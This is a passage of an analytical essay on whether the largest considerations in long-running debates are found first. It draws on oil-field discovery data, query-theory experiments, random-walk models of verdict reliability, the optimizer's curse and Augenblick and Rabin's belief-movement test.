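The American figures give only moderate support to the idea that the largest fields are found first. Oil & Gas Journal's *Declining oil giants significant contributors to U.S. production* reports that explorers had found nearly two-thirds of the oil in major fields outside Alaska by 1935. But the average size of those fields seems to have declined only modestly since 1910. In the same journal's *Giant US oil fields evaluated by trap type, reservoir parameters, other properties*, the giant fields were discovered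 between 1871 and 1991, and half had been found by the end of 1937, slightly after the midpoint of that period. So the giants were found early only if explorers had found much less than half of the country's 31,000 fields by then.

Leaving out Alaska also matters, because the largest oil field in the United States, Prudhoe Bay, is there and was not discovered until 1968. Explorers may find the largest fields first within each region and still find the largest of all very late, if they are slow to reach its region.

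In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) looked for the same pattern in science. He assumed that large asteroids, large mammals and light elements are the easiest to find. He then calculated the average size of the things scientists discovered each year and fitted an exponential decline curve.

| Discoveries | Measure of ease | Time for the average to halve | Share of the variation the curve explains |
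|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, 1802–2008 | Diameter | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammals, 1760–2003 | Body mass | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements, 1669–2006 | 1 ÷ atomic weight | 93 years | 35% |

The curve fits minor planets well but fits mammals and chemical elements poorly. Arbesman notes that the decline for mammals may be partly because most mammals are small. Yet the pace of discovery stayed steady, at about 250 mammal species and four elements per decade. He explains this by treating the rate of discovery as effort multiplied by ease, with effort growing as ease fell.

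His study is about how easy things are to find, which can be quite different from how important they are. For example, plutonium is heavier than uranium, and chemists first made it in the winter of 1940–41, after they had found nearly all the lighter elements. Less than five years later, a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki.

The analogy between oil fields and arguments is weakest in how size affects discovery. A large oil field covers more ground, so a drill is more likely to hit it, but a consideration that matters a great deal to people in a thousand years may leave no trace today. Size probably helps discovery in everyday matters, because people talk about large effects that hurt or benefit them. It helps much less with effects that nobody has experienced.

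A consideration also differs from an oil field because its size often depends on what else a person has counted. The argument that someone will build nanotechnology anyway has no effect on the verdict until the person has counted the dangers, and then it removes a large part of their weight.

### Why large considerations may come late

Some considerations matter only in combination. Bostrom defines a "crucial consideration component" as an argument, idea or piece of data that is not crucial by itself but has a substantial chance of playing a central role in a crucial consideration. Suppose a charity persuades people to eat less beef. One component is that many of them will eat chicken instead, which alone only makes the campaign look less useful. Another is that one cow provides as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, a fact that seems unimportant until it is combined with the first.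 Together they imply that the campaign may greatly increase the number of animals on farms.

Each new component can be paired with every earlier one, so the tenth adds nine possible pairs, for a total of 45, and the twentieth adds 19, for a total of 190. If a small, fixed share of pairs is important, and people keep finding components at a steady rate, important discoveries will become more frequent over time. But the components in most pairs are unrelated, and somebody has to notice the pairs that are related.

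A discovery can also show that far more is at stake than previously thought. Bostrom points out that insects are so numerous that, if they are sentient, a policy's effects on them might outweigh its effects on people. The same might be true of processes inside AI systems, such as reinforcement learning algorithms, if they have moral status and run in enormous numbers.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about unawareness (not having conceived of a possibility), describes a typical series of such discoveries. A person starts with global poverty, then learns that farmed animals outnumber humans, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings may outnumber all of them. Finally, the person may consider beings throughout a multiverse.

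Larger considerations tend to be found later because people begin with the beings who are near and visible, and many more are further away. If each scale is far larger than the last, the latest discovery can outweigh everything before it, as in the heavy-tailed walks. But the verdict reverses only if the effects at the larger scale point the other way. The evidence also tends to get weaker as the scale grows, so the expected effect may grow much more slowly than the number of beings.

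People also search for considerations in ways that don't depend on how large the considerations are. They look where it is interesting or comfortable, question conclusions they dislike more than ones they like, and take many of their ideas from friends and from the founders of their field.

### Which reasons come to mind first

Psychologists have measured the order in which people think of reasons. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan introduced query theory in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug typically demand about twice as much money for it as people choosing between a mug and cash would accept instead of the mug. They proposed that people value things by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the answers to the first question make the answers to later ones harder to recall. Owners think first about reasons to keep the mug, while choosers think first about the cash.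 When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the difference in price disappeared.

In *The reference dependence roots of inaction inertia*, Pogacar, Brigden and colleagues (2023) asked 831 students to imagine that they could buy a $100 amusement park pass for $90. One group was told they had already missed a chance to buy it for $40, another was told they had missed a price of $80, and a third was told of no earlier offer. The students typed their thoughts one at a time, rated how likely they were to buy the pass on a scale from 1 to 11, and then marked each thought as a reason for or against buying.

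Those who imagined having missed the $40 price gave an average rating of 4.95, compared with 6.67 for those who read of no earlier offer, although the pass and its price were the same for both groups. Their thoughts were also less favourable, averaging 0.00 on a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour), compared with 0.28 for the other group. The missed bargain made objections come to mind sooner. On a scale from −1 (every objection first) to +1 (every favourable reason first), the averages were −0.03 and 0.27.

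The way a choice is described has a modest effect on the order in which people think of reasons. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combines results from 27 papers. Across 11,202 participants, the effect was 0.34 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each of two groups given different descriptions, the person expected to think of a certain kind of reason earlier would do so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

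The order of people's thoughts also affects what they choose. In the same meta-analysis, the description normally changed choices by 0.92 standard deviations, but by only 0.39 when researchers manipulated that order. *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes et al., 2020) reports a similar result for a problem about treating a disease. People who read about the outcomes as gains listed arguments for the safe option earlier and more often than those who read about the same outcomes as losses. The two groups' choices differed less when the researchers controlled which arguments people considered first.

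These experiments are good evidence that the order in which people think of reasons depends on things other than importance. They are much weaker evidence about long debates, because the participants spent minutes on a small or imaginary decision, whereas many people have argued about hardware and growth for years and have had time to correct each other. The researchers also did not measure how important each reason was, so the results do not show that people find small reasons first. But they suggest that a debate that starts with "should we fund this?" could have a different first rung from one that starts with "should we allow this?"

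### The pessimistic induction

DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that past discoveries of sign-flipping considerations are evidence that more remain to be found, an argument he calls a pessimistic induction. One of his examples comes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to benefit the distant future. These people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably not have thought of the enormous value of bringing the scientific revolution forward.

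His more recent examples include:

- Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI seemed clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it.
- Telling people that farmed animals are intelligent may lead them to eat a larger number of smaller animals.
- In 2024 many people worried about AI grew sympathetic to nationalising American projects so that they could outcompete China. If China was unlikely to win anyway, the main effect might be to make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI.
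- Preventing a nuclear war seems plainly good, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that an early war with weaker weapons might have frightened humanity into preventing a much worse one.

In the last two examples, a consideration makes an action look worse without proving that it does more harm than good. DiGiovanni adds that when one project displaces another, even a small correction can flip the sign of the net effect. Suppose a person's work on project A is worth 10 but draws somebody away from work on project B worth 9. The net effect is +1. If A turns out to be worth 8, the net effect is −1, although A is still a good project. Small considerations found late can therefore reverse a verdict when the alternatives are close in value, but the stakes are then also small.

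Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026) is a question-and-answer thread with DiGiovanni, held on the EA Forum in July 2026. In it, Ben West asked for the clearest case of people who were confident that an action was good and then, after learning something new, became confident that it was bad. West did not think DiGiovanni's examples were that clear. He guessed that most people who gave early warnings about AI had always thought their work might do more harm than good.

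West also objected that people had known about these risks and misjudged them. In 2011 Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. In 2015 somebody told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was doing more harm than good for this reason. West thought he had first read about small animals replacing large ones in a post from 2007.

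His other objection is that people in effective altruism have mostly stopped talking about crucial considerations and undiscovered causes, which they discussed a lot when he became involved. At conferences, he now mostly hears a more precise version of what people were saying in 2016. He accepts that effective altruists may be bad at this kind of research, or that the next big discovery may still be to come.

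DiGiovanni replied that many of these were arguably cases of coarse awareness, in which people knew roughly that their work might backfire but gave the risk too little weight because they did not know the specific ways it could happen. He counts such cases as evidence for the induction. He also thinks West's standard is too strict, because a new consideration that moves a very uncertain estimate from positive to negative is still some evidence that the first verdict was fragile.

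DiGiovanni is right that misjudging a known risk can reverse a verdict just as completely as missing it. But coarse awareness makes his induction hard to test, because almost any later discovery falls under some vague earlier worry. West's standard has the opposite problem, since one blog post in 2007 does not show that the people running campaigns had allowed for the risk. A fairer test would be whether their estimates at the time gave it roughly the right weight, but few of them wrote such estimates down.

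DiGiovanni's examples also share a weakness with Bostrom's ladders, because they include discoveries that reversed a verdict without counting those that confirmed one. West's evidence about the trend is one person's memory of conferences, and it doesn't account for how hard people were looking. Under Arbesman's formula, new considerations could have become rarer because few are left or because fewer people are searching for them. Another participant in the thread thought effective altruism was too young to provide much evidence either way and suggested going back a thousand years, to examples like gunpowder, which alchemists seem to have discovered while looking for a way to live forever.

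The two views are compatible in that people may have thought of most of the considerations and still be badly wrong about how large they are. Verdicts could then keep reversing after people had stopped discovering new considerations. This seems to fit the hardware and growth ladders, where most of the main considerations are at least ten years old and the dispute is now largely about numbers. DiGiovanni argues that undiscovered considerations justify suspending judgment, which is a separate question.

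### Estimating what is still missing

In principle, people could estimate how many considerations they have yet to find, for example by plotting a discovery curve, which shows the number of distinct items found against the amount of searching. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) compares discovery to collecting coupons from packets, where new coupons are common at first but later packets mostly contain duplicates. If all the items are equally hard to find, the fraction found after time T is roughly 1 − Ae^(−rT), where r is the rate of discovery and A is a constant that depends on the starting point.

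If three equal periods of searching produce 16, 8 and 4 new considerations, and the halving continues, about four are still missing (2 + 1 + ½ and so on). But if some considerations are much harder to find than others, the search slows once people have found the easy ones, and this estimate will be far too low.

Another method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. This chance is roughly the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. For example, if researchers ask many people for considerations about a policy and collect 200 answers, of which 24 are considerations that only one person mentioned, the chance that the next answer is new is about 24/200, or 12%.

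Nautilus describes how scientists use related methods to estimate the number of different words in a book from a sample of its pages, or the number of minerals on Earth. Mineralogists recognised 5,327 minerals when the article appeared, and knew most of them from only a few occurrences. Many rare finds are a sign that others have yet to be discovered.

Neither method estimates how important the missing items are. Oil geologists, by contrast, have methods for estimating the sizes of deposits they haven't found. Kaufman (1986), in *Finite Population Sampling Methods for Oil and Gas Resource Estimation*, describes how to do this from the sizes of known deposits and the order in which they were discovered. Tarach (2023), in *Supplementary Derivations for Section 3*, works out the mathematics of a similar method for estimating the total number of fields in the Gulf of Mexico and Norway.

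Estimates of the oil fields left to find depend heavily on assumptions about the search. *Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?* (Schuenemeyer, Kaufman and Faith, 2016) examined the systems that the American and Canadian governments used to make these estimates. Part of the procedure drops the assumption that the chance of discovery is proportional to size, which substantially changes the predicted number and sizes of the remaining fields. Even the sizes of known fields are uncertain. The National Academies note that estimates of how much oil a field can produce increase as engineers learn more, which makes it harder to estimate the sizes of undiscovered fields.

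Nobody seems to have a dataset that could show whether the largest considerations are found first. It would need to include every consideration about a question, whether or not it changed the verdict, and record when people found it, how hard they were looking, and how large its effect was by a fixed standard. Researchers would also need a rule for when two arguments count as the same consideration, since "hardware overhang", for instance, could be one entry or several.

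A reasonable start would be a small experiment in which two groups separately list the considerations that bear on a policy. If one group lists 20, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists, the second group has found half of the first group's items. If it has also found half of all the considerations, there are about 30 in total, and the two groups have missed about five. The groups would have to work independently, because people who have read the same books will think of the same things and the estimate will be too low. Even if the combined list is five-sixths complete, one of the missing five could matter more than the other 29 combined.

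## How reliable is a verdict after a few rungs?

In the example of the two groups, 25 of about 30 considerations had turned up and five were missing. The additive random-walk model gives the chance that the missing five would change the verdict. Suppose that the considerations are independent and that their effects all follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Once a person has counted n of N considerations, the chance that the present total has the same sign as the final one is

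1/2 + arcsin(√(n/N)) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. For 25 out of 30, this comes to about 87%. After five rungs it is 75% if there are ten considerations in all, 67% if there are 20 and 57% if there are 100.

The formula comes from plotting a point whose horizontal position is the total so far and whose vertical position is the total still to come, each divided by its typical size. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The total so far is positive to the right of a vertical line through the centre. The final total is positive on one side of a second line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines has a cosine of √(n/N). The two totals have different signs when the point lands in either of the two narrower wedges between the lines. With five considerations out of ten, the angle is 45 degrees, so the wedges take up 90 of the 360 degrees and the signs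 differ 25% of the time, the same figure given earlier for any doubling of the number of considerations.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives this proof and calls the result Sheppard's formula, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) notes that Stieltjes proposed it earlier.

In this model, a person has to count about 65% of the considerations to be 80% sure of the final sign, and about 90% of them to be 90% sure.

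If considerations shrink, n/N is replaced by the share of the total sum of squared step sizes that the person has already counted. If each consideration is typically 0.8 times as large as the one before, the first five account for 89% of the sum, even if the series never ends, and the chance that the sign is right is also about 89%. With a factor of 0.95, that chance is only 72%. A person on the fifth rung usually knows neither how many considerations there are nor how fast they shrink.

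### Narrow and wide leads

These figures are averages over leads of every size, but a person also knows how large their own running total is. Given that total, the chance that its sign will match the final one is

Φ(|total| ÷ spread of what remains)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. The spread is the square root of the sum of the squares of the remaining step sizes, so if 36 considerations of size 1 remain, the spread is 6.

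After five of ten equal considerations have been counted, the verdict has a 66% chance of being right if the split is 3–2, 89% if it is 4–1 and 98% if it is 5–0, counting a final tie as half right. The average is 75%, weighted by how often each split occurs. But someone whose verdict has just flipped at the fifth rung must have a 3–2 split, so their chance of being right is 66%.

A narrow lead after many considerations can therefore be less reliable than a wide lead after a few. Suppose there are 100 considerations of equal size. Someone who has counted 64, with 33 in favour and 31 against, has a lead of 2. The spread of what remains is 6, so the chance that the same side will be ahead after all 100 is 63%. Someone who has counted only ten, with nine in favour, has a lead of 8 against a spread of 9.5, which makes the chance 80%. The first person has counted more than six times as many considerations,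 but most of them cancelled out.

Sports analysts use the same calculation. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes a basketball model by Stern in which the home team's chance of winning is Φ of the ratio of its expected final lead to the spread of the scoring still to come. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) tested a similar model on about 40,000 games in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*. When basketball teams are evenly matched, a team leading by 18 points at half-time, or by 10 with just under eight minutes left, has a 90% chance of staying ahead for the rest of the game. Its chance of winning is about 95%, because it still wins half of the games in which the other team catches up.

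The model fitted basketball and hockey well, but small leads in American football were much safer than it predicted, especially in college games. Clauset and colleagues suggest that college teams are often badly mismatched, so an early lead is a sign of which team is better as well as a head start.

The same may be true of considerations. If a person initially thought every share of favourable considerations equally likely, nine favourable considerations out of ten would raise the chance that the final verdict is positive from 80% to more than 99%. A split of 33 to 31 would raise it only from 63% to 66%. The 99% figure would be lower if the nine shared a premise.

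### What a 57% chance is worth

A verdict can be better than chance and still not justify much. Suppose a policy would do either $1 billion of good or $1 billion of harm, and the chance that it is good is 57%. Its expected value is 0.57 × $1 billion − 0.43 × $1 billion = $140 million. If the policy costs nothing, adopting it is therefore better than tossing a coin to decide. But it is not worth paying $200 million for. And if the possible harm were more than about a third larger than the possible good, the policy would not be worth adopting even for free.

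In the table, a person stops after five considerations. The third column shows the most they should give up to act, as a share of the stakes, when the good and the harm would be equally large. The last column uses the random-walk model, in which the stakes vary. It compares the average gain from acting whenever the total so far is positive with the gain of someone who knows in advance whether the final total will be positive.

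| Considerations in all | Chance that the sign is right | Most worth paying, as a share of the stakes | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 14% | 22% |
| Endless, each 0.8 times the last | 89% | 79% | 94% |

The last column is higher than the third because most mistakes happen when the final total is close to zero, so they do little damage. The error rate therefore somewhat understates the value of an early verdict, though a verdict after five of 100 considerations still yields less than a quarter of the possible gain.

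The number of such decisions also matters. A foundation that makes 100 unrelated decisions of similar size, each with a 57% chance of being right, has about a 90% chance of getting more of them right than wrong. A government that makes one irreversible decision with the same odds has a 43% chance of being wrong. The foundation loses most of its advantage if all its decisions depend on one belief, for example that faster growth makes the world safer.

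### Why a new argument should move the estimate less

So far we have assumed that anyone who finds a consideration also learns its size. In practice people have to estimate the size, and a new argument may seem to overturn the verdict only because they have overestimated it. Bostrom advises anyone who meets a radical new argument to assume that the resulting changes in expected value are "probably smaller than they appear". They should still revise their estimate, but by less than the argument seems to call for.

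His reason is that people keep discovering new crucial considerations. But if the undiscovered considerations are independent and equally likely to point either way, they make the final total more uncertain without changing its expected value. They justify shrinking the estimate only if they tend to cancel or reverse what people already believe. For example, if an argument puts the value of a project at +100, and there is a 30% chance that a later discovery will turn this into −100, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

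Errors in the estimates are a more general reason. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options. Similarly, someone who has read 30 arguments and remembers the most impressive one probably overestimates its strength.

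The curse weakens when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the chance of choosing the best of the three rises from 33% to 73%. (The original paper had put that disappointment at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have believed without it, a method called shrinkage. In the simplest case, the adjusted estimate is

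weight × new estimate + (1 − weight) × prior guess

where the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²). The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through an example with charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives and a prior guess of zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For a speculative charity with errors of 200, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the same estimate becomes 50.

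Shrinking a single estimate towards zero never changes its sign, but it can determine whether a new argument flips a verdict. Say that a project's running total, already adjusted, is +60 lives, and a new argument seems to show a further effect of −250. Taken at face value, the argument lowers the total to −190. If it is as reliable as the estimates for the first kind of charity, its adjusted effect is −200, the total is −140, and the verdict flips. If it is as unreliable as the estimates for the speculative kind, its adjusted effect is −50, the total is +10, and the verdict doesn't change.

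The verdict stays positive in the second case, but it is hardly reliable. The true effect of the new argument still has a standard deviation of about 89 around the adjusted figure of −50. Even if the +60 is exactly right, the true total has a Φ(10 ÷ 89), or about 54%, chance of being positive.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is expecting too much from a choice, which may still be the best available. That is right when all the estimates are equally uncertain, because shrinkage then leaves their order unchanged. When some are much more uncertain than others, the choice itself can also be wrong. A simulation by titotal modeled a choice among 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones that were no better on average. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. After shrinkage,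 the choice was a well-studied charity 90% of the time, and the choice between the best-looking charity of each kind was right 75% of the time.

In medicine and psychology, researchers can use large collections of earlier results to estimate how much to shrink a newly measured effect. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, used 86 replications of psychology studies and 178 late-stage drug trials. Someone who knew nothing about the field would put the chance that a result has the wrong sign at 2.5% if it barely reaches statistical significance. They estimate that chance at about 9% in psychology, where they would divide the measured effect by 1.7, and about 3% in the drug trials, where they would divide it by 1.15. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used a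 broader set of 23,747 medical trials and found that a barely significant result overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average.

There is no such collection for arguments about the far future, because nobody has seen how large the effects turned out to be. Both spreads in the formula are then guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to them. In the example above, they decide whether the verdict flips. titotal adds that the errors may be correlated, which weakens the curse, and that shrinking an estimate people have already discounted for weak evidence may discount it twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, partly because it rests on a single experiment. Shrinkage is still better than taking a surprising argument at face value, which amounts to guessing that the argument contains no error.

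### Resilient and fragile credences

A credence is a degree of confidence, and two equal credences can differ in how easily they would change. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, compares a coin toss with the question of whether it is before noon in a place he has never heard of. He might answer 50% to both. His credence about the coin is resilient because more thought about an ordinary coin will leave it at about 50%, while the other is fragile because a few seconds on the internet will move it close to 0% or 100%.

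The two credences justify the same bet if it has to be placed immediately, but they differ in whether it is worth looking further first. Lewis therefore recommends stating an estimate along with how far it is likely to move. His example is a 12% chance of famine that he would expect to shift by six percentage points if he spent another five hours on it.

In the random-walk model, a 57% chance that the sign of the total is right can be resilient or fragile, depending on how many considerations remain. The chance is 57% when the total is 1.7 and 95 considerations of size 1 remain, and also when the total is 0.4 and five remain. The next consideration will change the chance to 53% or 61% with 95 to go, and to 38% or 76% with five to go. So the next few considerations make little difference early in a long search, but a narrow lead late in the search is fragile, and a little more work will probably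 settle the matter.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis considers whether economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. He expects that thinking about it for an hour, a week or a decade would change his central estimate but reduce his uncertainty only a little. These expectations are consistent as long as he can't predict which way the estimate will move.

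Suppose Lewis's central estimate is +20, with a standard deviation of 100, and a week of thought will reduce the standard deviation to 95. The variance (the standard deviation squared) then falls from 10,000 to 9,025. For a coherent reasoner, the expected fall in variance equals the average squared movement of the central estimate, so the estimate will typically move by √975, or about 31. That is enough to change its sign about a quarter of the time. But if a decade of thought also reduced the standard deviation only to 95, he could not expect it to move the estimate any further than the week would. If he expects a decade to change his mind much more than a week would, he should also expect to be noticeably less uncertain at the end of it.

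He thinks fragile credences about important questions deserve more attention than they get. It is harder to find out whether growth is good in the long run than how many deaths a mosquito net prevents, but the answer matters far more, even for judging the value of the net. But he sees no point in studying how a small movement of his hand might cause or prevent a distant hurricane. The stakes could be enormous, but he knows he will never find out which movement is better.

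Lewis says in a footnote that if questions like growth led to an apparently endless ladder of considerations, each reversing the sign, he would treat them like the hurricane and be roughly indifferent. Whether he should be depends on how the considerations work. If each one has a 10% chance of reversing everything before it, an estimate of +100 has an expected value of +80 after one more consideration, about +33 after five and about +1 after 20, so indifference is reasonable. If they instead add to the total and are equally likely to point either way, the expected value stays at +100 however many are still to come, even though the chance that the final sign is positive falls towards 50%.

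## What frequent changes of mind reveal about the reasoning

A run of reversals may mean that a question is hard, or that the person answering it gives too much weight to whichever argument they heard last. An outsider who cannot judge the arguments can still look at how the person's confidence moved. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that requires only the probabilities the person stated along the way.

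People who learn something should, on average, become more certain. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

### Movement and uncertainty

Suppose a person gives a probability p that an action does more good than harm. Their uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. If p goes from 50% to 70% and back to 50%, the movement is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, but the uncertainty is the same as at the start. Excess movement is belief movement minus the fall in uncertainty, so here all 0.08 is excess.

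For a coherent reasoner, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If p is the present probability and q is the next one, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A coherent reasoner's expected value of q is p, so the right side is zero on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coins land in turn and tracks the probability that both are heads. It starts at 25%. Half the time the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, and the movement is 1/16. Otherwise the probability rises to 50%, and the second coin takes it to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75). Any other way of finding out the answer from the same starting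 probability also has an average movement of 3/16, no matter how many steps it takes.

The distances must be squared because, if a coherent reasoner's probability moved back and forth in tiny steps, the plain distances could add up to any total.

### How many swings are too many?

A coherent reasoner who starts at 50% has an expected movement of at most 0.25, however long they think. Movement is never negative, so if it reached 5 more than 5% of the time, its average would exceed 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A single record with a movement of 5 or more is therefore evidence against coherent reasoning at the usual 95% level.

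This cutoff uses only the average, so it is much higher than necessary. Augenblick and Rabin lower it to 2.69 by bounding how much the movement can vary, and to 2.07 with a more complicated proof. Their numerical calculations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31, but they have not proved this.

To apply these cutoffs to a ladder, suppose a person starts at 50%, moves to 70% at the first rung, and then swings between 30% and 70%. The first move adds 0.2² = 0.04, and each swing adds 0.4² = 0.16. If the person instead moves to 90% and then swings between 10% and 90%, the first move adds 0.4² = 0.16, and each swing adds 0.8² = 0.64.

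| Cutoff | Swings between 30% and 70% needed to reach it | Swings between 10% and 90% needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 8 |
| 2.69 | 17 | 4 |
| 2.07 | 13 | 3 |
| 1.31 (unproved) | 8 | 2 |

The cutoffs apply even if nobody ever learns whether the action was good, because learning the answer could only add to the movement.

Someone who picks two confidence levels in advance, say 30% and 70%, can use a much stricter limit than one that has to allow for every possible pattern of changes. Let s be the chance that a coherent reasoner who is now at 70% will ever fall to 30% or below. Their expected later confidence must be 70%. That average is at most 30s + 100(1 − s), which assumes they end at 100% whenever they don't fall, so s can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. The same limit applies to climbing from 30% back to 70%. The chance of four more full swings after reaching 70% is therefore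 at most (3/7)⁴, or about 3%.

| Levels chosen in advance | One more full swing | Four more | Six more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | At most 82% | At most 45% | At most 30% |
| 30% and 70% | At most 43% | At most 3% | At most 0.6% |
| 10% and 90% | At most 11% | At most 0.02% | At most 0.0002% |

The person has to choose the two levels before looking at the record, because afterwards they could easily find a pair that makes almost any record look bad.

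The nanotechnology ladder has six reversals after the first verdict. If a person's confidence in the first verdict alternated between 55% and 45%, their record would be unremarkable. If they were 90% sure of every verdict, a coherent reasoner would produce such a record less than once in 500,000 tries. Bostrom did not say how confident a person should be at each rung, so his ladder is no evidence of bad reasoning. Any such record is also weaker evidence of bad reasoning if someone chose it because of its reversals.

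The test is much better at detecting too many changes of mind than too few. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who has an even chance of getting through a campaign without a gaffe, and who will win if he does. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly. If he wins, a coherent observer's probability has climbed from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, which counts as almost no movement under the test. So when a person's confidence grows steadily and never reverses, we cannot tell from one record whether the person is stubborn or the evidence simply arrived in small steps that all pointed the same way.

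### Why a coherent probability settles

The limit on swings also explains why a coherent reasoner's probability must eventually settle. After it reaches 70%, the expected number of further full swings between 30% and 70% is at most 3/7 + (3/7)² + (3/7)³ + ..., which equals 3/4. The sum is also finite for any other pair of levels. A probability that never settled would have to swing between some pair of levels forever, and the chance of that is zero.

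By the martingale convergence theorem, any martingale confined to a fixed range converges with probability 1. A coherent reasoner on a deliberation ladder therefore cannot expect to keep being strongly persuaded first one way and then the other.

The theorem can't be used to predict when a person's probability will settle. It may stay at 60% for a century because nobody has found anything new, and then change sharply. The verdict can also keep flipping if the probability converges to exactly the point at which the person would switch from acting to not acting.

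### Why estimates of net value can keep swinging

Estimates of value have no such limits because, unlike probabilities, they have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of estimates, however erratic, there is some situation in which a coherent reasoner would almost certainly produce it.

A coherent reasoner can expect many reversals if each likely reversal is balanced by a very unlikely surprise in the other direction. Suppose an action will turn out to be worth either +1,000 or −1,000, and the present estimate is +1. The next consideration has a 99.8% chance of lowering the estimate to −1 and a 0.2% chance of settling it at +1,000, so the average is still +1. From −1, the next consideration will, with the same probabilities, either raise the estimate to +1 or settle it at −1,000. The reasoner then has an 82% chance of reversing the verdict at every one of the next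 100 rungs, and can expect about 500 reversals before the surprise arrives.

Throughout these reversals, the person's probability that the action is good stays close to 50%. An estimate of +1 corresponds to a probability of 50.05%, and an estimate of −1 to 49.95%. A hundred reversals add only 0.0001 to the belief movement.

To judge a record of such estimates, we need to know how large the reasoner thought the remaining surprises could be. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected movement of an estimate (again the sum of squared changes) equals the expected fall in its variance. If the true value must lie between a minimum and a maximum, the expected movement can be no more than

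(maximum − present estimate) × (present estimate − minimum)

In the example, this limit is about 1,000,000, while each reversal adds only 2² = 4. If the action could never be worth more than +3 or less than −3, the limit would be 2 × 4 = 8, and a coherent reasoner could expect no more than two reversals on average.

For an ordinary decision, such as whether to replace a boiler, people usually know roughly how much is at stake, and a dozen large reversals would be suspicious. For anything that affects the long-term future, the range of possible stakes is enormous, so the limit on large reversals is too loose to be useful. A person on such a ladder can still record, at each rung, the probability that the action does more good than harm, and can test that record even when they cannot test the estimates.

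### How people change their minds

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their forecasts at any time. The volunteers' beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random errors in reporting could also produce excess movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain this much.

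Some people seem to habitually change their minds too much. Among forecasters who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between excess movement in the first half of a year and in the second half was 0.71. These forecasters were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, came much closer to the ideal. In about 286,000 sporting events, the odds moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once the researchers removed very small bets. Markets may cancel out some individual mistakes, but this average also combines too much movement early in a game with too little near the end. A baseball website's automatic forecasts moved about 7% too little.

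An excess of 20% is modest. It would raise the expected movement of someone who starts at 50% from 0.25 to 0.30, far below the 2.07 that would cast doubt on a single record. A ladder with a dozen large swings would therefore show far more movement than these forecasters typically did, and far more than a coherent reasoner would.

People change their beliefs too much when they exaggerate new evidence or forget part of the old evidence. Suppose someone is 20% sure of a claim and then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. They should now be 50% sure. If they give their earlier opinion only half its proper weight, they will be 67% sure.

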